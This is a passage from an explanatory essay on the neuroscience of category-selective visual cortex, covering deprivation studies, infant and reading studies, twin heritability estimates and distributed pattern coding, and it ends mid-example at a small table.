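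Rosenke and colleagues ran a fairer test by building an atlas from all but one of their 19 volunteers and using it to predict the regions of the person left out. They repeated this for each volunteer. After surface alignment, and at the best threshold for each region, the Dice coefficient between the predicted and actual regions ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Word regions scored lowest, closely followed by two of the face regions. Small regions tended to do worse, partly because a shift of a few millimetres can move a small patch completely off its target.

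Rosenke and colleagues also checked which category the voxels in each predicted region responded to most. In the predicted face regions, 52% to 72% of the left-out person's voxels responded most to faces, depending on the region, while 10% to 43% responded most to bodies and 2% to 25% to written characters. Predictions were more accurate for some body regions on the outer side of the brain, where 80% to 94% of voxels responded most to bodies. They used volume alignment here, so a better method might improve the figures somewhat.

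A readout that pooled the predicted face region would therefore usually respond more to faces than to anything else, making it a usable but imprecise face detector. The same approach fails for words. Mitchell and colleagues tried four word regions based on group data, two of their own and two published by other researchers, and none responded more to text than to other stimuli when applied to individual brains.

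Scanning more people would not remove the problem. The accuracy of the atlas by Rosenke and colleagues stopped improving at around 12 to 14 people. By then the average is well known, and the remaining error comes mostly from differences between individuals and noise in their scans. Natural selection has acted on vastly more brains, but it too could only arrive at the best average position.

A narrow target misses some people's regions, but widening it does not help much because it then takes in a lot of cortex that does something else. Wolna and colleagues drew boundaries large enough to capture most people's language areas, and found that an individual's language voxels filled only 9.4% of the space inside them. Most of these bounded areas also contained cortex that responded to a difficult spatial memory task and not to language.

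These tests are limited as evidence about genes because the templates match brains largely by their folds, while growing fibres follow molecules. If the molecular gradients track the functional regions more closely than the folds do, a genetic rule could locate those regions more accurately than an atlas. It could also be less accurate, because researchers build an atlas knowing where the regions ended up in adults.

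Even if the fibre reached the right region every time, the region's total activity would show little more than that a face, a scene or some text was probably present. Persichetti and Dilks have proposed that the place area is suited to recognising a kind of place, such as a coffee shop, but not a particular coffee shop. Telling one person's face from another's would still require separate weights for individual neurons, and weights that work in one brain may fail in another, as with Anna and Ben.

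## Why these regions form where they do

Almost every reader has a visual word form area in roughly the same part of the brain. Illiterate adults lack the region. Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* that reading has been widespread in most societies for only a few hundred years. So a region's position can be fairly predictable even when what it responds to must be learned. Genes would only need to make one patch of cortex better suited than others to learning a certain kind of input. Face and place regions may form in the same way, but primates have been looking at faces for millions of years, so genes might also specify what face regions respond to.

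### Competing explanations

The explanation that assumes the most innate structure is that the cortex evolved a face domain, a patch with a built-in template for faces, or at least an innate bias towards them. If so, the patch should respond more strongly to faces than to other objects at birth or soon after, even in an animal that has never seen a face.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* argues instead that the innate structure is a map of the visual field. Early visual areas pass this map on to later ones, so some patches of high-level visual cortex mostly serve the centre of gaze and others the periphery. Newborn monkeys and humans already have such maps. People look straight at faces and words, while a room or a landscape fills the whole view, so experience with faces would build up in cortex that serves central vision. That cortex also tends to prefer small, curved shapes, because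 its neurons respond to smaller parts of the image. On this account, an animal that never sees faces should have no face region, and the position of a region for a new category should depend on where its images usually fall on the retina.

Alternatively, long-range connections may determine where a region forms. Written words, for example, are useful only if information about them reaches the language areas, so the best place to learn them may be a patch of cortex already connected to those areas. If so, these connections should be present before learning, and they might determine where the regions for some categories form even in a person who cannot see.

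Categories may also compete for cortex, in which case the position of one region depends partly on the space its neighbours already occupy. The visual map, long-range connections and competition could all act together.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while they raised three macaques by hand. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could still hear and smell them. They had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and several play sessions a day. They saw faces only during test sessions, which took at most two hours a week and mostly showed other things. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

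By 200 days of age, the controls had four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face responses there or anywhere else. Their maps were fairly stable between scans, but only because of voxels that preferred objects. With those voxels included, the average correlation between scans was 0.66 in the deprived monkeys and 0.86 in the controls. Without them, it fell to 0.02 in the deprived monkeys and 0.72 in the controls.

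The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex seemed normal, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places and a normal map of the visual field. Their hand patches were larger than those of the controls, averaging 311 voxels compared with 202, but the strongest hand responses were deep in the groove, where hand patches normally lie. The hand patches had therefore probably not taken over the area where face patches would have formed.

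Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. The controls looked more at faces, even before their face patches had formed, while the deprived monkeys looked more at hands. This supports the visual-map account, because a habit of looking at faces would repeatedly place them at the centre of gaze. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that the habit is learned.

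That conclusion is less secure. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites earlier experiments in which Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. Arcaro and colleagues reply that the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals, but the sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that the animals had no preference. Arcaro and colleagues' own deprived monkeys saw no pictures of faces until they were over 90 days old, so their study could not detect a preference that was present at birth and then faded.

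A similar objection applies to the patches themselves. The experiment rules out a face domain that develops regardless of experience, but it cannot rule out one that exists at birth and withers if the animal never sees a face. Arcaro and colleagues wrote that the best evidence for an innate domain would be category-selective patches at birth or a genetic marker for them, and that nobody had reported either.

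### How early the regions appear in infants

Recent scans of awake infants suggest that learning has less time to form these regions than previously thought. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, showed infants videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Their main analysis covered 33 infants aged about 2 to 9 months. They searched a large area around the usual site of the fusiform face area, using part of each infant's data to select the 5% of voxels that were most face-selective, then measured those voxels' responses in the remaining data. The voxels responded more to faces than to any other category, even in the younger group, aged 2 to 5 months. A face region further back in the brain was clearly selective only in the older group.

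Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*. In 32 infants aged 2 to 9 months, all three known scene regions responded more to scenes than to the other stimuli. This was also true of the 22 infants who could not yet crawl, or were probably too young to, so the regions do not depend on experience of navigating independently. The preference was already present in the younger half of the sample (average age 3.7 months). Kamps and colleagues estimate from text-message surveys of 222 caregivers that infants of that age have spent about 147 waking hours being carried or pushed facing forward.

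The simple visual features tested (motion, fine detail and straight edges) did not account for the preference. Removing the signal shared with early visual cortex weakened the preference. The remaining preference was statistically significant in the full sample but not in the smaller sample with preregistered predictions.

These studies provide less evidence about exact positions. Kosakowski and colleagues' search area extended well beyond the adult face region, and neither study found group-level activity at particular points that remained significant after correction for the many points tested. Kamps and colleagues did find a stronger preference for scenes in the scene search areas than in nearby face areas, so the cortex is at least coarsely divided.

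Other studies put the onset later. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* tested six infants and found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used scalp electrodes and detected face responses only after 4 months of age. In macaques, selectivity for still pictures of faces appears at around 200 days, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, which suggests that infants' early responses to face videos may reflect motion and simple image features. Differences in equipment, stimuli and sample size could explain much of the disagreement.

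The largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), analysed scans of 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. The infants saw pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, but faces were not one of the categories. Patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, already distinguished the categories at two months, even after the researchers controlled for the pictures' size, colour, elongation and compactness. The correlation between these patterns and a simple division into animate and inanimate things was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

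O'Doherty and colleagues compared each infant's pattern with other infants' patterns, voxel by voxel, so the categories could emerge only if the infants shared some of their layout. The shared part was very small. At two months, the average correlations between infants' patterns in this cortex were below 0.01 in absolute value, while in adults they reached about 0.07. Noise lowers both figures, probably the infants' more.

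It is still unclear whether two months of blurry vision is enough to learn these categories. Kamps and colleagues mention an artificial network trained on 200 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera, which reached 70% of the accuracy of a strong conventional model. But the video came from an older child, and very young infants see much less detail. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that innate responsiveness to categories works together with fast learning.

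### A region for Pokémon

Pokémon characters are too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for them, so they offer a cleaner test of what determines where a region forms. Jesse Gomez, Michael Barnett and Kalanit Grill-Spector scanned adults who had played Pokémon intensively as children. The game requires players to tell apart hundreds of small, similar-looking characters, and all the participants had played it on the same handheld device, with a small square screen held at about arm's length. The visual-map account therefore predicts a Pokémon region in the cortex that serves the centre of gaze.

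Stanford University's *Stanford researchers identify brain region activated by Pokémon characters* (2019) describes a study of 11 people who had played Pokémon as children, two of whom co-authored the study. Their brains responded more to the characters than the brains of people who had not played as children. The responses were in the occipitotemporal sulcus, the groove that usually contains the word region. Janini and Konkle (2019), in *A Pokémon-sized window into the human brain*, explain that this patch responds most strongly to what is at the centre of gaze and lies next to a face region. It covers centimetres of cortex and contains millions of neurons, so years of play had changed the cortex on a large scale.

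Gomez and colleagues argue that only the small central image correctly predicted the location, and that the characters' shape, apparent size and resemblance to animals did not. Janini and Konkle call the evidence indirect, because all the players saw the characters at about the same size. A direct test would require raising two groups of children with different objects at different visual sizes, which ethics boards would be unlikely to allow.

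Experiments with monkeys suggest that position in the visual field only partly explains where these regions form. Young monkeys trained to distinguish letters develop patches for them, while adults given the same training do not. In a later experiment, monkeys learned three sets of shapes, all viewed in the same part of the visual field. Janini and Konkle report that the animals developed three separate patches, arranged in the same order in each brain. Shape must therefore also influence where a region forms.

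If the map account is broadly right, the region forms in a similar place across players' brains partly because they all used the same kind of device. Children who had seen the same characters on a cinema screen might have developed the region elsewhere. A region's predictable location can therefore depend on a predictable environment as well as on genes.

### Ten children learning to read

Researchers can watch a region form as children learn to read. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten French six-year-olds about every two months, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and scanned eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies, and pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared. None could read more than seven words a minute at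 the start, but they averaged 33 by the end of the first school year.

In the first two scans, no area preferred words. The word region became detectable in the group at the fourth scan, about four months after school began. By the end of the study, eight of the ten children had a clear word region at or near the usual adult site. The ninth had a weaker cluster there that narrowly missed the strict statistical threshold, and the tenth, the second-worst reader, had only a tiny peak.

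Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues then looked back at how the future word voxels had responded before the children could read. These voxels had responded slightly more to tools than to other things, and they lay near the face voxels but were distinct from them. As the children learned to read, the voxels kept their earlier preference among the pictures and responded more strongly to words. The areas for other categories did not shrink measurably. The response to words seems to have developed in cortex that was not yet strongly specialized for anything else.

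Blauch and colleagues describe a second long-term study with a somewhat different result, in which words took over voxels that had weakly preferred limbs, and the preference for limbs declined. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues had not tested limbs separately. The limb finding fits the adult scans by Pillet and colleagues, in which word clusters lie among areas that prefer hands. Neither study supports the older idea that words take over cortex already devoted to faces.

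### Connections that exist before reading

Weak commitment cannot by itself explain why the word region forms in this patch. Saygin, Osher, Norton and colleagues (2016) tested the role of connections in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*. They scanned children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8. Some of the scans used diffusion imaging, which infers the routes of nerve fibres from how water moves in the brain. A child's connections at 5 predicted where that child's word region would be at 8. Connections may therefore account for some of the differences between people as well as the average position.

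Five-year-olds have already seen a lot of print and heard years of speech, so their connections might reflect experience. Newborns provide a stricter test. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) used scans of infants within a week of birth to measure functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two areas rises and falls together at rest. Language areas were more strongly connected to the future word region than to neighbouring patches of visual cortex that also serve central vision. This may explain why words form a region in one of these patches and not in the others. But newborns have no word region, so the researchers inferred its site from where it lies in older people, and correlated activity does not prove a direct fibre connection.

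Some connections seem to develop later. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* found that the word region's link to Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe, emerged at about age 6 and strengthened until age 20. Its links to language areas further back showed no such change. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026) found no link between the word region and that part of the frontal lobe in children in their first months of school. Connections present at birth may be enough to favour a location, while reading strengthens or adds others.

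The word region is also well placed for reading. According to *The reading brain*, the region receives detailed information from central vision and has routes to areas that process the sounds and meanings of words. Together, these may be why it forms in a similar place in people who read very different scripts.

### Competition and the two hemispheres

The word region is usually stronger in the left hemisphere, while face responses tend to be stronger in the right. But people whose language relies mainly on the right hemisphere tend to have their word region there too, as expected if its location depends on its connections to language areas.

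Face processing tends to favour the right hemisphere, and one explanation is that learning to read shifts it there. Several findings are consistent with this. At the site of the left word region, literate adults respond less to faces than illiterate adults do. In the ten French children, face responses on the right increased with reading speed. Kosakowski and colleagues found no difference between the hemispheres in infants' responses to faces.

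When Blauch and colleagues measured word and face responses relative to objects, they did not find that people with a stronger leftward bias for words also had a stronger rightward bias for faces. Direct competition between words and faces would predict that relationship. In a larger public dataset, face and tool responses tended to be stronger in opposite hemispheres, while face and body responses tended to be stronger in the same one. Face responses also tended to lie on the opposite side from language and on the same side as areas that process social interactions. Blauch and colleagues suggest that language displaces social processing from the left temporal lobe, and that face processing then shifts to the right along with social processing.

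These correlations are across adults, so they cannot show which bias came first. A weaker kind of competition also remains possible. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues' findings fit the idea that word responses occupy uncommitted cortex in the left hemisphere and prevent face responses from later spreading into it, without displacing existing ones.

### People who have never seen

People born blind have no visual experience. Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020), in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*, cite studies in which they listened to sounds associated with different categories. The layout of responses in their ventral temporal cortex resembled that of sighted people. Researchers have also reported face-selective responses on the fusiform gyrus when blind volunteers explored models of faces by touch.

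These results count against the idea that looking at things determines where category regions form. Other kinds of experience could still play a role, since blind people touch faces and hear voices throughout their lives, and long-range connections could carry that information to the usual patches. The results also do not directly conflict with the findings from face-deprived monkeys, because Arcaro and colleagues tested only the animals' responses to pictures. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the organisation of the visual field persists in people born blind, so the visual map could still influence where other senses deliver their input.

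Other studies have found much larger changes. Marina Bedny and others have shown that in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken language, and respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. In blind readers of Braille, the area where the word region usually forms also responds to the grammar of spoken sentences, but in sighted people it does so little, if at all. Without visual input, this cortex seems to take on processing from the language areas it is connected to.

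The two sets of findings are compatible, since a patch could keep a coarse preference for some categories while taking on new functions. Together they suggest that sight affects the broad layout of these regions less than it affects what they encode. An innate readout that targets the location of the word region could reach the same tissue in a sighted and a blind person, but it would receive information about the appearance of written words in the sighted person and about the grammar of speech in the blind person.

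## What twin studies show about genes and the layout of the cortex

Researchers use twin studies to learn how genetic differences affect the cortex, just as they use studies of face-deprived monkeys and people born blind to learn how changes in experience affect it. They compare people who share all their genes with people who share fewer to estimate how heritable a feature of the brain is. They have done this for features ranging from networks that span the cortex to patterns a few millimetres across.

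### How the twin method works

Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ from person to person. Twins of both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more closely than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance is probably genetic.

The usual calculation splits the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. A comes from genes, C comes from surroundings that twins share, and E comes from whatever makes twins in the same home differ. Identical twins share A and C, while fraternal twins share C and only half of A. With MZ for identical (monozygotic) and DZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins, the expected correlations within pairs are:

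rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of A, so doubling the difference gives the heritability, h²:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

Falconer's formula estimates heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. As an invented example, suppose the size of a face region has a correlation of 0.40 in identical twins and 0.28 in fraternal twins. The heritability is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.28) = 0.24. Shared environment accounts for another 0.16 of the variation, and unshared environment and measurement error account for the remaining 0.60.

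The formula assumes that the effects of genes add up and that parents are no more alike genetically than two people chosen at random. It also assumes identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. If parents dress identical twins alike and keep them in the same class, and this makes their brains more similar, the formula will count the effect as genetic.

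Researchers also have to know which twins are identical. In *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex* (Alvarez, Finlayson and colleagues, 2021), 19 of the 36 pairs initially described themselves as fraternal, but genetic tests indicated that five of those 19 were probably identical. Counting those five as fraternal would have raised the fraternal correlation and lowered the estimate of heritability.

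Measurement noise also lowers the heritability estimate, because errors in the two twins' scans are unrelated and therefore count towards E. If half of the variation in the invented example were noise, the true correlations would be 0.80 and 0.56, and the true heritability 0.48. E also includes chance events during development, such as the path a growing fibre happens to take, so a large E doesn't prove that experience matters.

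Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) would be about 0.76 with 13 identical and 11 fraternal pairs. With 134 identical and 78 fraternal pairs, it would still be about 0.26, which is larger than the estimate itself.

Because brain maps contain thousands of measurements, researchers can correlate one twin's whole map with the other's and then average over pairs. Alvarez and colleagues point out, however, that doubling the difference between the averages for identical and fraternal twins does not give heritability in the classical sense. A newer method estimates how closely the similarity between every two people's maps follows their genetic relatedness, and it can detect small effects in modest samples. Its heritability estimates depend heavily on how noisy the measurements are at each point of the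 map, so a heritability of 0.1 for one kind of map and 0.3 for another may be weak evidence that genes influence the second more strongly.

### Networks that span the cortex

Anderson, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Heritability of individualized cortical network topography*, studied the coarsest scale. They used resting scans of 1,023 people, including twins and other siblings, to assign every point on each person's cortex to one of 17 networks. With total cortical area accounted for, the heritability of a network's size averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.60.

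The heritability of the networks' layout was lower, at about 0.14. Anderson and colleagues compared layouts using the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. In the left hemisphere, the average overlap was 0.70 for identical twins, 0.66 for fraternal twins and 0.64 for unrelated people. Unrelated people's networks therefore overlap nearly as much as identical twins' do, and even identical twins' networks differ over a good part of the cortex.

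People differ most in the association networks, which combine information from several senses and support memory, language and planning. Overlap between people averaged 0.55 for these networks and 0.77 for the networks for sight, hearing, touch and movement. Although association networks vary more, the heritability of layout was about the same in both kinds of network. The sizes of association networks were somewhat less heritable, at 0.34 compared with 0.40, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how networks scale with the size of the cortex.

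### Face, place and word regions

The first twin study of category responses was small. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Twin Study Indicates Genetic Basis for Processing Faces, Places* (2007), Thad Polk and colleagues scanned 24 pairs of twins as they looked at faces, houses, made-up words and chairs. The review *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development, Morphology, and Function* reports that 13 pairs were identical and 11 fraternal. Responses to faces and places were more alike in the identical twins, but responses to made-up words and chairs were not.

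One would expect this result if genes shaped the response to things that mattered throughout primate evolution, while the response to recent inventions was learned. But with so few twin pairs, the lack of a detectable genetic effect for words and chairs is weak evidence that there is none.

Abbasi and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs. They compared how strongly each point on the cortex preferred faces, bodies or places, and found significant genetic effects in only parts of each region. In the fusiform face area, for example, the affected points clustered towards the back and the midline. Several other face regions showed little genetic effect. Where the effect was significant, genes accounted for an average of about 25% of the differences between people.

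That figure is probably somewhat high, partly because points that pass a significance test tend to be ones whose estimates are too high by chance. The model also had no separate term for the effects of shared environment, so it would count any such effects as genetic. In the invented example above, such a model would give a heritability of 0.40 or more.

Abbasi and colleagues tested whether identical twins' maps matched merely because their brains had similar shapes. The points where responses were heritable overlapped little with the points where cortical folding, thickness or myelin was heritable. Identical twins' brains also needed more similar stretching to fit the template, but this was equally true where responses showed no genetic effect. Similar anatomy therefore does not seem to fully explain why the maps matched.

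Chen and colleagues, whose hand-drawn maps showed two face regions in most hemispheres, compared 121 identical and 75 fraternal pairs. Identical twins were more alike in the pattern of face responses and in the regions' connections with 12 large networks, but not significantly more alike in the patterns of thickness and myelin. The researchers used the same patch of the template for everyone, so part of the resemblance in face responses may arise because identical twins' face regions lie in more similar places. These results are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Anderson, Abbasi, Chen and their colleagues all used scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large study of young American adults.

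The word region is a useful comparison because its content is always learned. Park, Park and Polk (2012), in *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, scanned 16 pairs of identical twins as they compared real words, pronounceable made-up words, strings of consonants and invented characters. The strength of the word region's response was less similar within pairs for real and made-up words than for consonants and invented characters. The twins in each pair had the same genes and had mostly learned to read in the same classrooms, so Park and colleagues attribute the difference to each person's own reading.

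Two checks support that interpretation. The measurements were not significantly less reliable for words, and randomly paired strangers showed no such difference between the four kinds of stimulus. But the study had no fraternal twins, so it could not separate the effects of genes from those of shared surroundings. It also measured the average strength of the response, not its position. Abbasi and colleagues cite other evidence that responses to words are heritable. They suggest that the heritable part may be an older preference for the centre of gaze in the patch of cortex where the word region forms.

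### Maps of the visual field

In early visual areas, researchers can compare the maps inside each region. Alvarez and colleagues showed twins a rotating wedge and expanding or contracting rings to find which part of the visual field each point of cortex responded to. After excluding three pairs, they had 19 identical and 14 fraternal pairs. In the first three visual areas, V1 to V3, both the borders of the areas and the maps inside them were more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins.

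The researchers then examined separate features of the maps, including the direction from the centre of gaze that each point responded to most strongly and how much of the visual field it responded to. They estimate that both features had a heritability of around 10% to 20% in V2 and V3. Doubling the difference between the average correlations gave higher figures, from 28% to 36%, so the estimates depend considerably on the method.

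A third feature, the preferred distance from the centre of gaze, was less heritable. Abbasi and colleagues suggested that heritable differences in category regions might partly reflect the map of central and peripheral vision. This result gives that idea little support, although V1 to V3 lie well before the category regions and the map could vary differently in later areas.

Twin comparisons can also give different results for two features of the same map. In *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance around the visual field*, researchers measured how V1 divides its surface between directions of view. The imbalance between horizontal and vertical directions was generally more alike in identical than in fraternal twins. The imbalance between up and down was about equally alike in both kinds of twins, though there was only half as much data for it.

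### Fine patterns in children

A readout for one concept would need to distinguish patterns within a region. The closest twin evidence comes from *The LEGO theory of the developing functional connectome* (2022), published in 2024 as *Dissociation of Reliability, Heritability, and Predictivity in Coarse- and Fine-Scale Functional Connectomes*. Busch, Rapuano and colleagues analysed resting scans of 1,115 children aged 9 and 10, including 170 identical and 219 fraternal twin pairs.

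The researchers divided the cortex into patches and measured how strongly activity in each patch rose and fell with activity in the others. They made a coarse measurement by averaging all the points in a patch before comparing patches, and a fine one by keeping the points separate, which preserved the pattern of connections inside the patch. They made both measurements after matching the children's brains by anatomy, and again after hyperalignment, a method that rotates each person's patterns into a common space so that similar ones coincide.

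To test reliability, Busch and colleagues split each child's scan into two halves and checked whether the differences between children found in one half also appeared in the other. With anatomical matching, the correlation between the halves was 0.34 for coarse patterns and 0.43 for fine ones. Hyperalignment raised the correlation for fine patterns to 0.86. Yet the heritability of fine patterns was only about 0.10 with either method, compared with 0.20 for coarse patterns matched by anatomy.

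Noise usually makes a trait look less heritable, so if genes influenced both scales equally, the more reliable measurement should have given the higher heritability estimate. Fine differences between children therefore seem to be real and mostly not genetic. They were also slightly related to behaviour. Hyperaligned fine patterns explained 1.8% of the variation in learning and memory scores, compared with 0.7% for anatomically matched coarse patterns. The two predicted general cognitive ability about equally well.

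Each child had less than 20 minutes of usable scanning, so some of the agreement between halves may reflect the child's state during the scan rather than a lasting feature of the brain. Busch and colleagues attribute the fine differences mainly to experience, but chance variation during development would produce the same result. "Fine" here means points a few millimetres apart on the cortical surface, which is still far coarser than single neurons.

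Other scans confirm that identical twins' brains differ by more than scanning error. *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks with a multivariate ACE modeling approach* compared whole-brain connectivity patterns from separate resting scans. Two scans of the same person were notably more alike than scans of two identical twins.

### Watching the same films

Resting scans show which areas tend to be active together, but not how a person responds to a particular sight or sound. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin and colleagues (2025) used scans of 178 people from the Human Connectome Project who had watched film clips on two days. The group included 51 identical and 34 fraternal twin pairs. The researchers divided the cortex into 400 patches and compared how activity in each patch rose and fell between every two people.

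Identical twins' responses were 24% more similar than fraternal twins' and 59% more similar than strangers'. Heritability was statistically significant on both days in 99% of the patches, but averaged only 0.064 on the first day and 0.068 on the second. These figures are low partly because of noise, since each person saw most clips once and each moment counts as a separate measurement. Connectivity patterns during the same films average over many moments, and their heritability was about 0.36.

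Twins' responses might match because their brains process the film in the same way, or because the same processing happens in the same place. Suppose one patch of Anna's cortex responds to voices at the front and faces at the back, and Ben's has the reverse arrangement. A point-by-point comparison would make their responses look different even though both patches contain the same two kinds of response. Hyperalignment corrects for such differences in layout, so if twins resemble each other partly because their layouts match, it should increase the similarity between strangers more than between twins and reduce the estimated heritability of the responses.

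Gruskin and colleagues found that aligning the responses within patches averaging about 10 square centimetres reduced heritability. It fell by 33% on the first day and 31% on the second when the alignment was based on the other day's films, and by 30% and 25% when it was based on resting scans. So genes affect where the cortex processes a film as well as how, and differences in layout explain roughly a quarter to a third of the measured heritability.

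Part of this effect comes from small shifts. The curve the researchers fitted to their film-based results implies that alignment within patches of one square centimetre would still reduce heritability by about 15%. Gruskin and colleagues conclude that genetic control of layout is greatest at the fine scale. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Busch and colleagues, because genes can slightly influence the fine layout even if most of its variation has other causes. The film study measured how much of a small genetic contribution comes from layout, while the study of children measured how much of all the variation is genetic.

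The heritability that remained after alignment could come from eye movements rather than from twins having similar codes for what they saw. People inherit tendencies in how they move their eyes, so identical twins may have looked at the same parts of the screen. Where viewers look doesn't change what they hear, and consistent with this explanation, responses in the auditory cortex were less heritable than their general similarity across people would predict.

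Another influence was the neural timescale, a measure of how long activity at a point in the cortex stays similar to itself. Adjusting for it reduced heritability by 20% to 30% in areas along the upper temporal lobe that process speech. The timescale is itself heritable, but the heritability estimates for its average across the cortex were 0.38 on one day and 0.75 on the other. The difference shows how imprecise a heritability estimate for a single number is with 85 pairs of twins.

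### Heritability and genetic specification

Heritability concerns only the differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers because genes guide the growth of the hand, but many of the differences in finger number among adults come from accidents. Finger number can therefore have low heritability even though genes largely determine it. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about the brain and warn that heritability does not measure how strongly genes encode a trait.

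For example, before comparing twins' visual maps, Alvarez and colleagues subtracted the average map of all the participants, because the arrangement that everyone shares would otherwise make any two people look alike. This was the right way to measure heritability, but it removed the part of the map that develops in every normal brain. So the low heritability of fine patterns in children doesn't rule out an innate circuit that everyone shares.

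Heritability also changes with the population. If half of a country's children never went to school, schooling would account for much of the variation in the word region, and the share due to genes would fall. If everyone then had the same lessons, that share would rise without any change in the genes. Most of the twins in the film study were white Americans, and all were between 22 and 36, so the figures may not hold elsewhere or at other ages.

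High heritability is no better evidence of a circuit that detects a concept. Pinel (2014) considers it plausible that the genetic factors behind handedness also affect which hemisphere contains the language areas and which has the stronger face region. Such genes would make the position of face responses heritable without containing any information about faces. The neural timescale is just as general, since it affects how long activity lasts and not what it represents.

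In the film data, heritability was over 50% higher for slow changes in activity than for the unfiltered signal, with the largest increase in association areas. Slow changes there tend to follow a film's plot and social content, so genes may influence how people process abstract content more than how they process simple sights and sounds. But Gruskin and colleagues inferred the type of content from the speed of the signal and did not vary it directly. Even if they are right, genes could affect how long someone keeps track of a story without specifying any of the ideas in it.

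Differences between identical twins are more informative than heritability about whether genes could hardwire a pointer to a code in the cortex. Both twins have the same genes, and so the same inherited rule for wiring a readout. If that rule directs a fibre to a fixed position, the readout works in both twins only if the relevant code is at that position in both brains. The scans suggest that a shared genome leaves much of the layout open, at least down to a few millimetres. This is a problem for hardwiring whether the variation comes from experience or chance, because genes could not specify the effects of either in advance.

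## Different fine patterns, similar relations between them

Even identical twins' brains differ in layout at a scale of a few millimetres. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, found that weaker responses, outside the places that respond most to a category, also indicate what a person is looking at. A readout that added up all the activity in one region per category would be less affected by differences in layout, but it would miss the information in those weaker responses.

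### Information outside the peaks

Haxby and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. They split each person's data into two halves and recorded the response pattern across the underside of the temporal lobe as a list with one number per voxel. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from one half correlated more strongly with the chair pattern from the other half than with the shoe pattern. The method was right in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

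The researchers then removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Within the small area that responded most to faces, accuracy was still 83%, and it was better than chance for every category except shoes. In a reanalysis of older data, the patterns for photographs also matched those for line drawings of the same category, so the patterns do not just reflect the brightness or contrast of particular photographs.

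These results challenged the modular view, in which a few areas are specialised for categories such as faces and places and work largely independently. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes this view as prominent. Haxby and colleagues proposed instead that the face area is part of an extended representation of all objects, in which weak responses matter as well as strong ones.

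The main disagreement is over whether the brain uses the information in the weak responses. A computer may tell a chair from a house using voxels in the face area, but that does not show that any neurons do the same. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, reached 83% accuracy on new data with an artificial neural network, but even a better classifier would show only that the information is there. In support of the modular view, electrical stimulation of the face regions disrupts face perception, and Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their results left open how brain damage can selectively impair face recognition. *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* also argues that faces may be a special class of stimulus. However, a region could matter most for recognising faces and still contain usable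 information about chairs.

In either case, a readout would need separate weights within a region to use this information. Haxby and colleagues had to analyse each brain separately because the methods then available for matching brains were too imprecise, so they could not test whether the same weights would work in different people.

### The same distances in two brains

In the example of Anna and Ben, the same firing rates occurred in different neurons. Two brains' patterns can also be related in less obvious ways. Suppose each brain has two units, which could be neurons or voxels, and we measure their activity relative to rest, so a negative number means that a unit is less active than at rest.

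| Stimulus | Brain A | Brain B |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Dog | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| House | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |

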